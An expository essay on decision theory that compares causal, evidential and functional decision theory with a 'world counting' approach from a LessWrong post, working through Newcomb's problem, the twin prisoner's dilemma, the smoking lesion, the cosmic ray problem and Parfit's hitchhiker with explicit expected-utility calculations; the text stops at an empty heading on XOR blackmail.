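# Choosing by weighing possible worlds: alternatives to causal, evidential and functional decision theory

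## Expected utility and the three standard theories

Decision theory studies how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Its standard rule is to maximise expected utility, which means choosing the option whose possible results have the highest average value, weighted by their probabilities. Theorists who accept this rule disagree about which probabilities to use, and the three standard answers are causal decision theory (CDT), evidential decision theory (EDT) and functional decision theory (FDT). Several less familiar proposals start from the same average. In these, the decision-maker lists the ways the whole world might be, including the decision-maker's own place in it, and must decide which worlds to include, how to weight them and which to drop after learning something.

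The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker is dry but encumbered whatever the weather (utility 5). Without it, the walker gets wet if it rains (utility 0) and stays dry and unencumbered if it does not (utility 10).

Taking the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5

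Leaving it at home: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

So the walker should take the umbrella. The utilities record both which outcomes are better and by how much. If the three outcomes had utilities of 4, 2 and 8, their order would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 rather than 4. Adding the same constant to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, never changes the ranking of the options. In the money examples below, one dollar counts as one unit of utility.

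A possible world is a complete way things might be, including what the decision-maker does and what it gets. For the walker four rough descriptions will do, one for each pairing of an act with the weather, where an act is what the decision-maker does at one moment of choice. Expected utility is then a sum over worlds:

EU(A) = sum over all worlds W of P(W if A) × U(W)

U(W) is the utility of world W, and P(W if A) is the probability of W supposing the decision-maker does A. Worlds in which the decision-maker does something else get zero weight.

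The weights have to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a student who reasons that he may as well not study, because the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it. His mistake is to give passing the same probability whether or not he studies, when studying makes it more likely. Everybody in the debate agrees that this is a mistake, but they disagree over what "if" should mean in P(W if A).

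### Three ways to suppose an act

Under EDT, the decision-maker treats the act as a piece of news. P(W if A) is the ordinary conditional probability, the one it should give to W after learning that it does A:

EDT(A) = sum over W of P(W | A) × U(W), where P(W | A) = P(W and A) / P(A)

The best act is then the one the decision-maker would be happiest to hear it had performed.

Critics of EDT answer that a sign of a good result is different from a cause of one. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes someone who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learned that she took the $1, we could reasonably guess that she had a good reason, perhaps a stranger nearby buying $1 bills for $1,000. But that gives her no reason to take the $1, since taking it with the world as it is would leave her poorer. English expresses this difference with two forms of "if", which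 *Causal decision theories*, a page on the Alignment Forum, contrasts using the murder of John F. Kennedy. Given that Kennedy was killed, we can safely infer that if Oswald didn't shoot him, somebody else did. The claim that if Oswald hadn't shot him, somebody else would have is much bolder, because it implies that a second gunman was ready to shoot.

CDT uses the second kind of "if". The decision-maker holds fixed whatever its act does not cause. In the version that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1981, the sum runs over hypotheses K, each a full account of how the things the decision-maker cares about depend causally on what it does now:

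CDT(A) = sum over K of P(K) × U(A and K)

The weights P(K) are the same for every act. One can also write CDT as a sum over worlds by replacing P(W | A) in the EDT formula with P(W | do(A)), a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The "do" stands for an intervention on a model of the world that sets the act to A, recomputes everything causally downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged. CDT has several other versions, and Gallow shows in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that the founding ones assign the same values to acts under a few background assumptions.

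Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, explains the contrast in terms familiar from medical statistics. EDT evaluates smoking by the average utility of people who actually smoke, while CDT uses the average utility people would have if an outside intervention made them all smoke. The two averages differ whenever smokers differ from other people in some way that smoking did not cause.

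FDT also works by intervention, but at a different place in the model. The decision-maker regards its choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function, its decision function, which takes in beliefs and observations and returns an act. It then asks what would follow if the function returned something else:

FDT(A) = sum over W of P(W | do(F = A)) × U(W)

F is the output of the decision function on the decision-maker's present inputs. When F changes, so does everything that depends on the same computation, wherever it is. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other's display, yet anyone who reads 7336 on one can expect 7336 on the other. They call this relation subjunctive dependence and distinguish it from coincidence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green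 one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. The formula requires supposing that a fixed computation gives an output it does not in fact give, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of how to do that.

They also say in a footnote that they would rather the decision-maker chose a policy than an act. A policy is a rule that fixes an act for every observation the decision-maker might make. If the walker will hear a forecast of either rain or sun before leaving, there are two acts but four policies: always take the umbrella, never take it, take it only on a forecast of rain, or take it only on a forecast of sun. Game theorists call much the same thing a strategy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) defines a strategy as a mapping from everything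 a player has done and seen so far to probabilities for the player's next action. Choosing a policy instead of an act makes no difference to the walker, or to the next problem, in which the decision-maker observes nothing relevant before choosing.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. The case prompted much of the work on CDT, including a 1978 paper in which Allan Gibbard and William Harper distinguished it from the evidential theory.

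A decision-maker faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the choice, a predictor (someone or something that forecasts the decision-maker's choice and acts on the forecast) put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Its forecasts are 99% accurate. The decision-maker knows all of this except what the forecast was.

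Four possible worlds are enough to describe the problem. In the table, p is the decision-maker's probability that the opaque box is full, before supposing any particular act.

| World | Payoff | Weight under EDT and FDT | Weight under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, opaque box full | $1,000,000 | 0.99 | p |
| One box, opaque box empty | $0 | 0.01 | 1 − p |
| Two boxes, opaque box full | $1,001,000 | 0.01 | p |
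| Two boxes, opaque box empty | $1,000 | 0.99 | 1 − p |

Under EDT, taking one box is strong evidence of a full box, and taking two is strong evidence of an empty one:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Under CDT, the contents of the box are already settled and no act can change them, so p stays the same in both sums:

One box: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = p × $1,000,000

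Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking two boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever p is. Someone who knows they follow CDT will expect the predictor to have foreseen this choice, and so might set p at 0.01. Under CDT, one-boxing is then worth $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000. The two theories now agree on the value of two-boxing but differ by $980,000 on the value of one-boxing, which the follower of CDT will not choose.

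FDT gives the same figures as EDT, $990,000 and $11,000, and so favours one box, but for a different reason. The predictor has an accurate model of the decision function, so supposing that the function gives a different output changes the forecast as well as the act. A second problem separates the two theories. Suppose that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless and enjoyable. Someone who follows the simple version of EDT will not smoke, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Followers of CDT and FDT will both smoke. The lesion does not compute anyone's decision function, so under FDT smoking adds pleasure without changing the probability of cancer. Some refinements of EDT permit smoking here, but they also lead to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

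Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, insists that the 99% accuracy must hold separately for people who take one box and for people who take two. If 99% of people take both boxes and the predictor forecasts two-boxing every time, it will be right 99% of the time overall, but the opaque box will be empty for everyone, and even a follower of EDT should take both. The decision-maker also must not know anything about herself that reveals the forecast. If the predictor's only question was whether she studies philosophy, a philosophy student who knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses.

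Under those conditions, the theories disagree even when the predictor's accuracy is only slightly above 50%. If the predictor is right with probability R, one-boxing is worth R × $1,000,000 under EDT and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing whenever R is above 0.5005. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, but EDT still values one-boxing at $600,000 in that case and two-boxing at $401,000.

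Fifty-seven years of argument over Newcomb's problem have produced no consensus. The usual case for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. Defenders of CDT reply that the predictor is rewarding irrationality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can grant that it would be wise to become a habitual one-boxer before the prediction and still hold that, once the boxes are on the table, the rational act is to take both. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can be unfair in this way. A predictor could give money to people who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet, which would be no reason to choose alphabetically. But they say Newcomb's predictor responds only to the act it foresees, not to how the decision-maker arrives at it.

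The deadlock persists partly because the two sides often score the theories differently or never say how they score them. Sjölander complains that authors regularly call one theory better than another without defining good performance. Yudkowsky and Soares define it as the average utility someone would get by facing the problem repeatedly, and one-boxing clearly does better on that measure. A defender of CDT can reject the measure because it compares people who were offered a full box with people who were offered an empty one.

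Neal thinks the answer depends on how the predictor works. A predictor using statistical patterns among groups of people could beat 50.05% with present-day methods, and against such a predictor Neal would take both boxes. He argues that near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If such a simulation would itself be conscious, a participant could not tell whether they were the person or the simulation. The simulation's choice causes the opaque box to be filled or left empty, so in that case CDT also favours one box. CDT's formula is unchanged, but the list of possible worlds now includes worlds in which the one deciding is inside the predictor.

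### A decision-maker inside its own model

EDT, CDT and FDT all give the same answer when a gambler bets on a die. Suppose a ticket costs $1 and pays $9 on a six. Buying it leaves the gambler $8 up with probability 1/6 and $1 down with probability 5/6, an expected gain of 50 cents. The theories agree because the die has no model of the gambler and its roll is not correlated with the decision to buy. The gambler can also write down the probabilities without considering what kind of person buys such tickets.

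Demski and Garrabrant (2019) draw the contrast in *Embedded Agency* with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, pressing buttons and watching the screen, and he can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect, and she is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. Her own choice is a fact about that world, like the weather or the contents of a box.

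Emmy's model of the world includes her own reasoning. This self-reference is not necessarily a problem, because a model can contain a label for "the output of this procedure" without containing the output itself, much as a person can talk about tomorrow's decision before making it. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene that shows how to build programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

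If Emmy is certain that she will not do A, EDT cannot give A a value to compare with her other options. P(A) and P(W and A) are both 0, so the EDT formula divides zero by zero. Yudkowsky and Soares add that someone who follows EDT and starts out certain of either one-boxing or two-boxing will do just that, whatever the boxes hold. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi concluded that people should not assign probabilities to the acts they are deliberating about. CDT does not need such probabilities, because it assigns weights to states that the act does not influence. They are harder to avoid when a theory starts from a list of complete possible worlds. Each world includes an act, so a single set of weights for the worlds implies a probability for every act.

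A further difficulty arises when the predictor and the decision-maker model each other. Suppose the predictor makes its forecast by simulating the decision-maker, and the decision-maker tries to work out the forecast by simulating the predictor. The simulated predictor has to simulate a decision-maker, who has to simulate a predictor, and so on without end, so neither calculation finishes. This regress can also arise without literal simulation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes it among learning agents, each of which has to predict others that are predicting it. Wyeth and colleagues describe it among players whose strategies depend on their beliefs about each other's strategies.

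Newcomb's problem avoids the regress because the decision-maker is told that the predictor's forecasts are 99% accurate, and so never has to model the predictor's reasoning. Two players who meet for the first time and try to outguess each other have no such figure to start from.

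## Listing the worlds and weighting them by probability

One way round these difficulties is to describe only what people do and what they get, and to leave their reasoning out. A contributor to the online forum LessWrong who writes as shminux proposed this in 2018, in a post titled *Decisions are not about changing the world*. He calls the method world counting. He doesn't set it out formally, but his examples follow roughly these steps:

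1. List the worlds that fit the description of the problem.
2. Drop the impossible ones.
3. Give each remaining world a utility and a probability.
4. Group the worlds by what the decision-maker does.
5. Compare the expected utilities of the groups.

In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the second step eliminates two of the four worlds, leaving one where one-boxers get $1,000,000 and one where two-boxers get $1,000. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, all four worlds remain, but one-boxing still has a much higher expected payoff.

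In shminux's view, followers of CDT, EDT and FDT get stuck reasoning about their own reasoning, while he considers only "recursion-free possible worlds". His description of a world covers what the decision-maker does and gets, but leaves out her list of worlds, which would include a world with her in it, making another list. The researcher Jessica Taylor pointed out in the comments on the post that this works only because the descriptions are rough. A full description of a world with a world counter in it would have to cover every world she considers, so each entry on the list would contain all the others. Rough descriptions are usually good enough when one person faces a box or a disease, but this is less clear when two world counters play against each other, because the probability of each world then depends on what the other player concludes.

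### Deciding as finding out

The method grew out of a view about free will. According to shminux, physics doesn't allow people to change the world just by deciding to. He compares a person to a passenger in an invisible car who guesses the upcoming landscape so well that she feels she is driving. On this view, making a decision means learning which possible world is the actual one. Someone who takes one box discovers that she is a one-boxer, and therefore that she lives in a world where the box is full.

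Several commenters objected that people decide and change things all the time in the ordinary sense of the words, and that cats and driverless cars do too. One said the same argument would imply that jumbo jets, atoms and everything else with parts don't exist.

Taylor suggested a way for both sides to be right. Suppose that the world has a detailed physical state l, and that a physical law t turns it into the next state, t(l). Suppose also that a function f translates each physical state into a coarse description, such as "she is deliberating", and that a looser law T lists the coarse states that could come next, such as "she takes one box" and "she takes both". The two levels are compatible if

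f(t(l)) is a member of T(f(l)) for every physical state l

In words, whatever physics produces is always something the coarse law allows. A person can then be a deterministic machine at the physical level and still make decisions that have effects at the coarse level. shminux did not dispute this, and compared it to how the laws of thermodynamics emerge from the motion of molecules. He objected only to the idea that a single physical state could lead to several different coarse states, which Taylor did not believe either.

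The view about free will does little to distinguish world counting from its rivals, because a determinist can follow CDT, EDT or FDT. As another commenter noted, Yudkowsky and Soares treat decisions as the effects of a decision algorithm, so their diagrams do not depend on free will either.

The comparison with a passenger is also misleading in one respect, because a passenger can learn what is round the next bend by waiting, whereas someone in front of Newcomb's boxes still has to work out what to take. Telling her that she will learn the answer when she has finished doesn't help her do that. *Learning can be deciding* gives the example of predicting a room's temperature ten minutes from now. The answer depends on whether the person predicting it opens the windows or turns on the air conditioning, so finding out how the world will be includes making a decision.

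### Twins who reason alike

World counting is easiest to see in the psychological twin prisoner's dilemma, which Yudkowsky and Soares use to introduce FDT. Twins sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and her twin gets nothing. The twins know they reason the same way, but neither can influence the other.

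A follower of CDT treats her twin's choice as settled. If q is the probability that the twin cooperates, cooperating is worth q × $1,000,000, and defecting is worth $1,000 more. So she defects, her twin does the same, and each leaves with $1,000. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem in another form, with the twin in place of the predictor.

Shminux excludes the two worlds in which the twins choose differently. Given what the twins know about each other, he says, such worlds are no more possible than worlds in which 1 = 2. He dismisses the information about separate rooms and causal independence as "meaningless verbal fluff". The remaining worlds are one in which both twins cooperate, worth $1,000,000, and one in which both defect, worth $1,000, so cooperating is the better choice.

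Striking a world off the list amounts to giving it a weight of zero, and the twins need not be perfect copies for the argument to work. Suppose they make the same choice 90% of the time, whichever choice it is:

Cooperate: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Defect: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

A defender of CDT would reject these weights, just as she rejects the corresponding ones in Newcomb's problem. Her reason is the "fluff". If nothing passes between the rooms, she would say, the chance that her twin cooperates is the same whatever she does.

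Which worlds are left to compare also depends on what counts as impossible. If the twins' shared reasoning in fact leads them to cooperate, then in a world where they both defect, the same reasoning from the same starting point reaches a different conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that no such world exists, just as there is none in which 6288 + 1048 is something other than 7336. By that standard, only one of the two remaining worlds is possible, and the agent has no other world to compare it with.

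Taylor asked how to construct the worlds for acts that the decision-maker does not take. shminux replied that "I am a one-boxer" and "I am a two-boxer" are both possible for him until he has worked through the problem. So a possible world is one that the decision-maker cannot yet rule out. This explains why the twins can delete the mismatched worlds and keep both matching ones, but it also makes the list shorter as they think. A twin who becomes certain that she will cooperate has no world left to weigh in which she defects. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this by treating hypothetical scenarios as something like notes on scratch paper, where one can write down a supposition known to be false and still work out what to do from it.

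It is also easy to leave a world on the list that should have come off. The absent-minded driver, another of shminux's examples, passes two intersections that he cannot tell apart, and he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving the road at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The post lists these as three possible worlds and gives them no probabilities. But a driver who always does the same thing at an intersection will either leave at the first or drive past both, so he can never get the 4. That world is possible only if his behaviour varies, for instance because he tosses a coin. If he drives on with probability c at each intersection, his expected utility is

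(1 − c) × 0 + c(1 − c) × 4 + c² × 1 = 4c − 3c²

This is highest when c is 2/3, where it comes to 4/3. The three utilities alone would not have told him that.

### The cosmic ray problem

Yudkowsky and Soares devised the cosmic ray problem as an objection to EDT. Someone can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny probability p that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns this has happened, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

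shminux asks what "the opposite of what she would have done" amounts to in practice. He settles on a case in which she tries to take one bill, finds that she has taken the other, and realises that a ray must have hit her. That gives four worlds:

| World | Payoff | Weight, given what she tries for |
|---|---|---|
| Tries for $100, no ray | $100 | 1 − p |
| Tries for $100, ray, gets $1 | −$999 | p |
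| Tries for $1, no ray | $1 | 1 − p |
| Tries for $1, ray, gets $100 | −$900 | p |

Trying for $100 is worth $100 − $1,099p, and trying for $1 is worth $1 − $901p. The difference is $99 − $198p, so she should try for the $100 if p is below 50%. The cost of the check-up doesn't affect the choice, because a ray is equally likely whichever amount she tries for.

EDT runs into trouble when it groups the worlds by which bill an agent ends up holding. Suppose that the chance of a ray is one in a million and that she is certain she will try for the $1. In every world where she takes the $100, a ray has hit her and she loses $900 overall. Taking the $1 is therefore better news, so she takes it. Her belief that she takes the $100 only when a ray strikes is then true.

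If s is her probability of trying for the $100, the probability of a ray, given that she takes the $100, is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s]

With s at one half, this is one in a million, and under EDT she takes the $100. She switches to the $1 only when s falls below about nine in a million. So what EDT recommends depends on what she already expected to do. Followers of CDT and FDT do not have this problem. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if you tell such agents they only take the $100 when a ray has hit them, they will ignore the warning, take the $100 and prove you wrong.

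shminux escapes the trap at the fourth step of his procedure, by grouping the worlds according to what she tries to do. This is a sensible reading of the problem, but he chose it before he did any counting. A follower of EDT who took her options to be attempts would get the same answer.

### The smoking lesion

Because people disagree so sharply about Newcomb's problem, some philosophers have looked for more realistic cases in which intuitions are clearer. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says in *Realistic Newcomb Problems* that the most famous are medical. The usual example is the smoking lesion, described earlier, which causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99% of people with the lesion get the cancer, and so do 1% of people without it. The decision-maker cannot tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her and not dying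 of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

She may smoke or abstain, have the lesion or not, and get cancer or not, which makes eight worlds. shminux listed all eight and concluded that smoking has the higher expected utility. Commenters then found mistakes in his table. His probabilities did not sum to 1, and he had given a utility of 0 to people with neither the lesion nor cancer, who should have received the $1,000,000 for staying alive. He had also assumed that only people with the lesion enjoy smoking. The table below corrects the mistakes and, for simplicity, gives the $1,000 to every smoker.

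| World | Payoff | Weight if the lesion is independent of the choice | Weight if the lesion goes with smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes, lesion, cancer | $1,000 | 0.495 | 0.891 |
| Smokes, lesion, no cancer | $1,001,000 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Smokes, no lesion, cancer | $1,000 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Smokes, no lesion, no cancer | $1,001,000 | 0.495 | 0.099 |
| Abstains, lesion, cancer | $0 | 0.495 | 0.099 |
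| Abstains, lesion, no cancer | $1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Abstains, no lesion, cancer | $0 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Abstains, no lesion, no cancer | $1,000,000 | 0.495 | 0.891 |

The weights sum to 1 within each act. In the third column, the lesion has a probability of 0.5 whatever she does. In the fourth, it has a probability of 0.9 if she smokes and 0.1 if she abstains. Neither set of figures comes from the problem, which does not give the probability of the lesion. The results are:

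| | Lesion independent of the choice | Lesion goes with smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | $501,000 | $109,000 |
| Abstaining | $500,000 | $892,000 |

So the same eight worlds, with the same payoffs, can favour either option. To see what makes the difference, write L for the probability of the lesion given the act. LessWrong's *Smoking Lesion* specifies that smoking and cancer have no further correlation once we know whether someone has the lesion, so the act can affect the weights only through L. The chance of avoiding cancer is 0.01 × L + 0.99 × (1 − L), or 0.99 − 0.98L, which gives

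Smoking: $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (0.99 − 0.98 × L if she smokes)

Abstaining: $1,000,000 × (0.99 − 0.98 × L if she abstains)

If L is the same in both lines, smoking is better by $1,000, however common the lesion is. If L is higher for smokers by more than about a tenth of a percentage point, abstaining is better. The choice therefore depends on the difference in L, and listing the worlds doesn't determine how large that difference is.

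The missing $1,000,000 matters because the faulty payoffs favour smoking under both sets of weights, which would hide the disagreement between EDT and its rivals. When the lesion is independent of the choice, the error lowers both options' scores by the same amount, so smoking still comes out ahead. If we instead use the weights in the fourth column, keeping the zeros and the assumption that only people with the lesion enjoy smoking, then smoking scores $9,900 and abstaining $1,000.

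#### Where the weights come from

In these terms, followers of CDT and FDT use the same L for both acts, while followers of the simple form of EDT let L vary with the act.

shminux also thinks she should smoke, but the reason he gives does not support it. He says that the 99% correlation between the desire to smoke and cancer is the only thing that matters, and that it makes no difference whether a lesion causes both or one causes the other. If all she has to go on is that smokers tend to get cancer and abstainers don't, the natural weights are like those in the fourth column, and she should abstain. To get the answer he wants, he has to hold the probability of the lesion fixed, and the obvious ground for doing that is the causal story he has just set aside.

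*Counterfactuals*, a 2019 LessWrong essay, has a version that shows the tension most clearly. In it, everyone with the lesion smokes and gets cancer, and everyone else does neither. Only two worlds fit. In one she smokes and dies, worth $1,000 at the prices above, and in the other she abstains and lives, worth $1,000,000. The same two amounts were left in the twins' dilemma. Someone who deletes the world where one twin cooperates and the other defects should, by the same rule, delete the world where she smokes and stays healthy, which implies that she should not smoke.

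Most people will nevertheless imagine a non-smoker lighting up without acquiring a lesion, but not a one-boxer taking both boxes without the predictor having foreseen it. The essay suggests two reasons. First, if the lesion works by sending hormones to the brain, imagining that the hormones fail to arrive contradicts the problem but not physics, whereas it is hard to imagine a brain's state not matching its own decision. Second, we would still recognise the lesion as a lesion if it caused only cancer, but we wouldn't call something a predictor if it didn't predict, so only the first change leaves us with what we count as the same problem. Both reasons are plausible as psychology. The essay itself concludes that these suppositions rest partly on social and linguistic convention, which is an awkward basis for a high-stakes decision.

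Yudkowsky and Soares have a better argument for treating the two cases differently. A follower of CDT will accept a binding commitment to take one box if it is offered before the predictor makes its forecast, because the commitment makes a full box more likely. She will turn down a binding commitment not to smoke, even one offered before the cancer spreads, because it does nothing for her chances of survival. The worlds and payoffs of the two problems can be made to match line by line, so they must leave out something that matters to her decision. The argument does not show that she should take one box if nobody offered her the commitment in time.

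EDT has its own defence, the tickle defence, which goes back to the philosopher Ellery Eells. If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, the decision-maker can notice the craving before she decides. She then learns nothing more about the lesion from lighting a cigarette, so L is the same for both acts. For example, if the craving makes her certain that she has the lesion, smoking is worth $11,000 and abstaining $10,000. This may also be the best way to rescue shminux's answer, since the correlation he mentions is with the desire to smoke and not with smoking.

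The defence works only if she can observe her own desires, but in the problem she cannot directly observe whether she has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares make this precise by supposing that she does not know which of two utility functions she has. Eells objected that this is unrealistic, and they agree. They add, in EDT's favour, that nobody would smoke in a population where everyone followed EDT, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. For her beliefs to be accurate, she would have to live among people who decide differently from her, without realising it. They recommend that philosophers abandon the problem.

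Schwarz does not mind if Newcomb problems rarely or never come up in real life, as long as we have a clear idea of what facing one would be like. It is hard to form such an idea of the smoking lesion. Before the agent can fill in the fourth column, she has to decide whether statistics about other people apply to her, and the details of the problem conflict on this point.

### Is world counting just EDT?

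Taken literally, the five steps are EDT. Suppose that every world on the list has a single probability, P(W), and that these sum to 1 over the whole list. The worlds in which the decision-maker does A then have a total probability of P(A), and to compare one group with another we have to divide by this total. Otherwise an act could score well simply because she expected to do it. Someone who is 99.99% sure that she will take both boxes from a perfect predictor would score two-boxing at 0.9999 × $1,000, or $999.90, and one-boxing at 0.0001 × $1,000,000, or $100. Dividing by the totals gives $1,000 and $1,000,000, as it should. The general formula is

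sum over worlds W in which she does A of [P(W) / P(A)] × U(W)

Since P(W) / P(A) is the conditional probability P(W | A), this is the formula for EDT.

Shminux's readers noticed the resemblance. One of them quoted the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who argues in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* that people should see themselves as choosing between worlds that differ in their past as well as their future. Ahmed thinks this picture arises naturally from EDT. Taylor guessed that shminux might be proposing to choose the act with the highest expected utility, conditional on the decision-maker's source code producing that act. This is also a form of EDT, in which the uncertainty is about a program's output.

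Shminux's answers differ from EDT's, though. He favours one-boxing, cooperating with a twin, smoking, and trying for the $100, which are also FDT's answers. He also agrees with FDT in Parfit's hitchhiker and XOR blackmail, where the decision-maker learns something before she acts. But Yudkowsky and Soares get their answers from a single rule, while shminux chooses his weights and groupings separately for each problem. He lets the contents of the box vary with the choice but doesn't let the lesion do so, and he groups worlds by acts in one problem and by attempts in another. Each choice is defensible, but none follows from the instruction to list the worlds and count.

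Taylor thought that if this was a decision theory at all, it was a variant of updateless decision theory, in which the decision-maker chooses a policy from the standpoint she had before observing anything. The comparison has some merit, because shminux often sorts worlds by the kind of person who lives in them, such as a one-boxer or someone who pays up, and being a certain kind of person is similar to following a policy. He says himself that his approach seems similar to updateless decision theory.

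His main reply was that he is "not proposing a decision theory". In his view, making decisions would require freedom of choice, which he denies, and he is only observing which possible worlds have which utilities for a given observer. Taylor accepted this and said she had misread him. She was looking for algorithms that make good decisions across a range of problems, and he was not offering one.

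The reply answers the objection, but it leaves little disagreement with CDT. Defenders of CDT already agree that one-boxers usually get $1,000,000 and two-boxers $1,000. They deny that this determines what they should take when the boxes are in front of them, and a description of who ends up with what does not contradict that.

Shminux also goes beyond description. He says that the model "lets us make better decisions" and that the twins would probably be smart enough to cooperate after reading his post. As one commenter observed, he is answering questions about what people should do, and readers will naturally take the answers as advice. Another said that declining to call something a decision theory doesn't stop it from being one. When pressed, shminux defends his model as useful and doesn't claim that it is true. But a useful model presumably brings its user more utility than they would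 have had without it, which is a counterfactual of the sort he wants to avoid.

It seems fairer to treat world counting as a way to lay out a problem. It becomes a decision theory when somebody supplies the weights. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a similar result, a theorem the philosopher James Joyce published in 1999. It shows that anyone whose preferences and judgments of likelihood satisfy certain axioms will want to maximise a weighted sum of utilities, but it leaves open how the weights should depend on the act. Joyce concluded that CDT and EDT agree about how to value prospects and differ only over the standpoint from which to assess an act.

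Listing the worlds is still worth doing. Writing out the eight worlds of the smoking lesion exposed a missing $1,000,000 and showed that the whole dispute depends on one difference in probability. But shminux always starts from a short story in which someone has already specified who matches whom, and how often. Taylor called finding a formal procedure for generating the list of possible worlds from a description of the world one is in an open problem.

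## Which worlds to keep after an observation

In the twins' dilemma and the smoking lesion, the decision-maker learns nothing new between hearing the problem and choosing. If she does learn something, it rules out some of the worlds on her list. Followers of CDT and EDT normally delete those worlds, rescale the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1, and look for the best act. Followers of an updateless theory keep every world, score whole policies over the full list, and carry out the part of the best policy that covers what they have seen.

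Most of the time both methods lead to the same act. Suppose the walker with the umbrella hears a forecast of rain, and call this observation O. The value of any policy splits into two parts:

EU(policy) = P(O) × (average utility in worlds with O) + P(not O) × (average utility in worlds without O)

The walker's response to a forecast of rain affects only the first average. It doesn't make the forecast more likely, and it makes no difference on days when the forecast is for sun. So the best policy includes the act that is best once she has heard the forecast. The two methods can disagree only if her response to O also affects how likely O is, or what happens in worlds without O. Either can happen when someone predicts her response.

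### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a lift to the city if she promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Once she is safely in the city, should she pay?

If the hitchhiker deletes every world in which the driver left her behind, she saves $1,000 by refusing to pay, so followers of CDT and EDT refuse. If they can foresee this in the desert, they can't promise to pay without lying, and the driver will almost certainly leave them there.

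In *Decisions are not about changing the world*, shminux keeps the desert worlds on the list. He notices that the problem gives no figure for how often the driver disbelieves an honest promise, and assumes that this never happens:

Would pay: −$1,000

Would refuse: 0.99 × −$1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

Even if the driver also disbelieved 1% of honest people, being a payer would be worth −$10,990, still far better than being a refuser. shminux concludes that the payer has higher expected utility "before the trip", which is when he scores her.

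### Transparent boxes

A version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Both boxes are transparent. The first holds $1,000, and the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second only if she predicted that the decision-maker would take just the second box after seeing both full. The decision-maker sees two full boxes. If the decision-maker deletes the worlds where the second box is empty, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking only the second is worth $1,000,000. Followers of EDT, who take one box when the contents are hidden, take both in this version.

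Over the full list there are four policies to compare. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, they score as follows:

| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

shminux agrees that taking both would make sense for someone looking at two full boxes, but adds that people who would do so hardly ever find themselves there. He also calls the transparency superfluous. For someone who keeps every world that is nearly right, since seeing the contents is worth only $10 to her. For a follower of EDT it is badly wrong. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe a variant in which the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. A follower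 of EDT prefers not to look, because he knows he would then take both boxes. A follower of CDT takes both either way and doesn't mind looking.

### XOR blackmail

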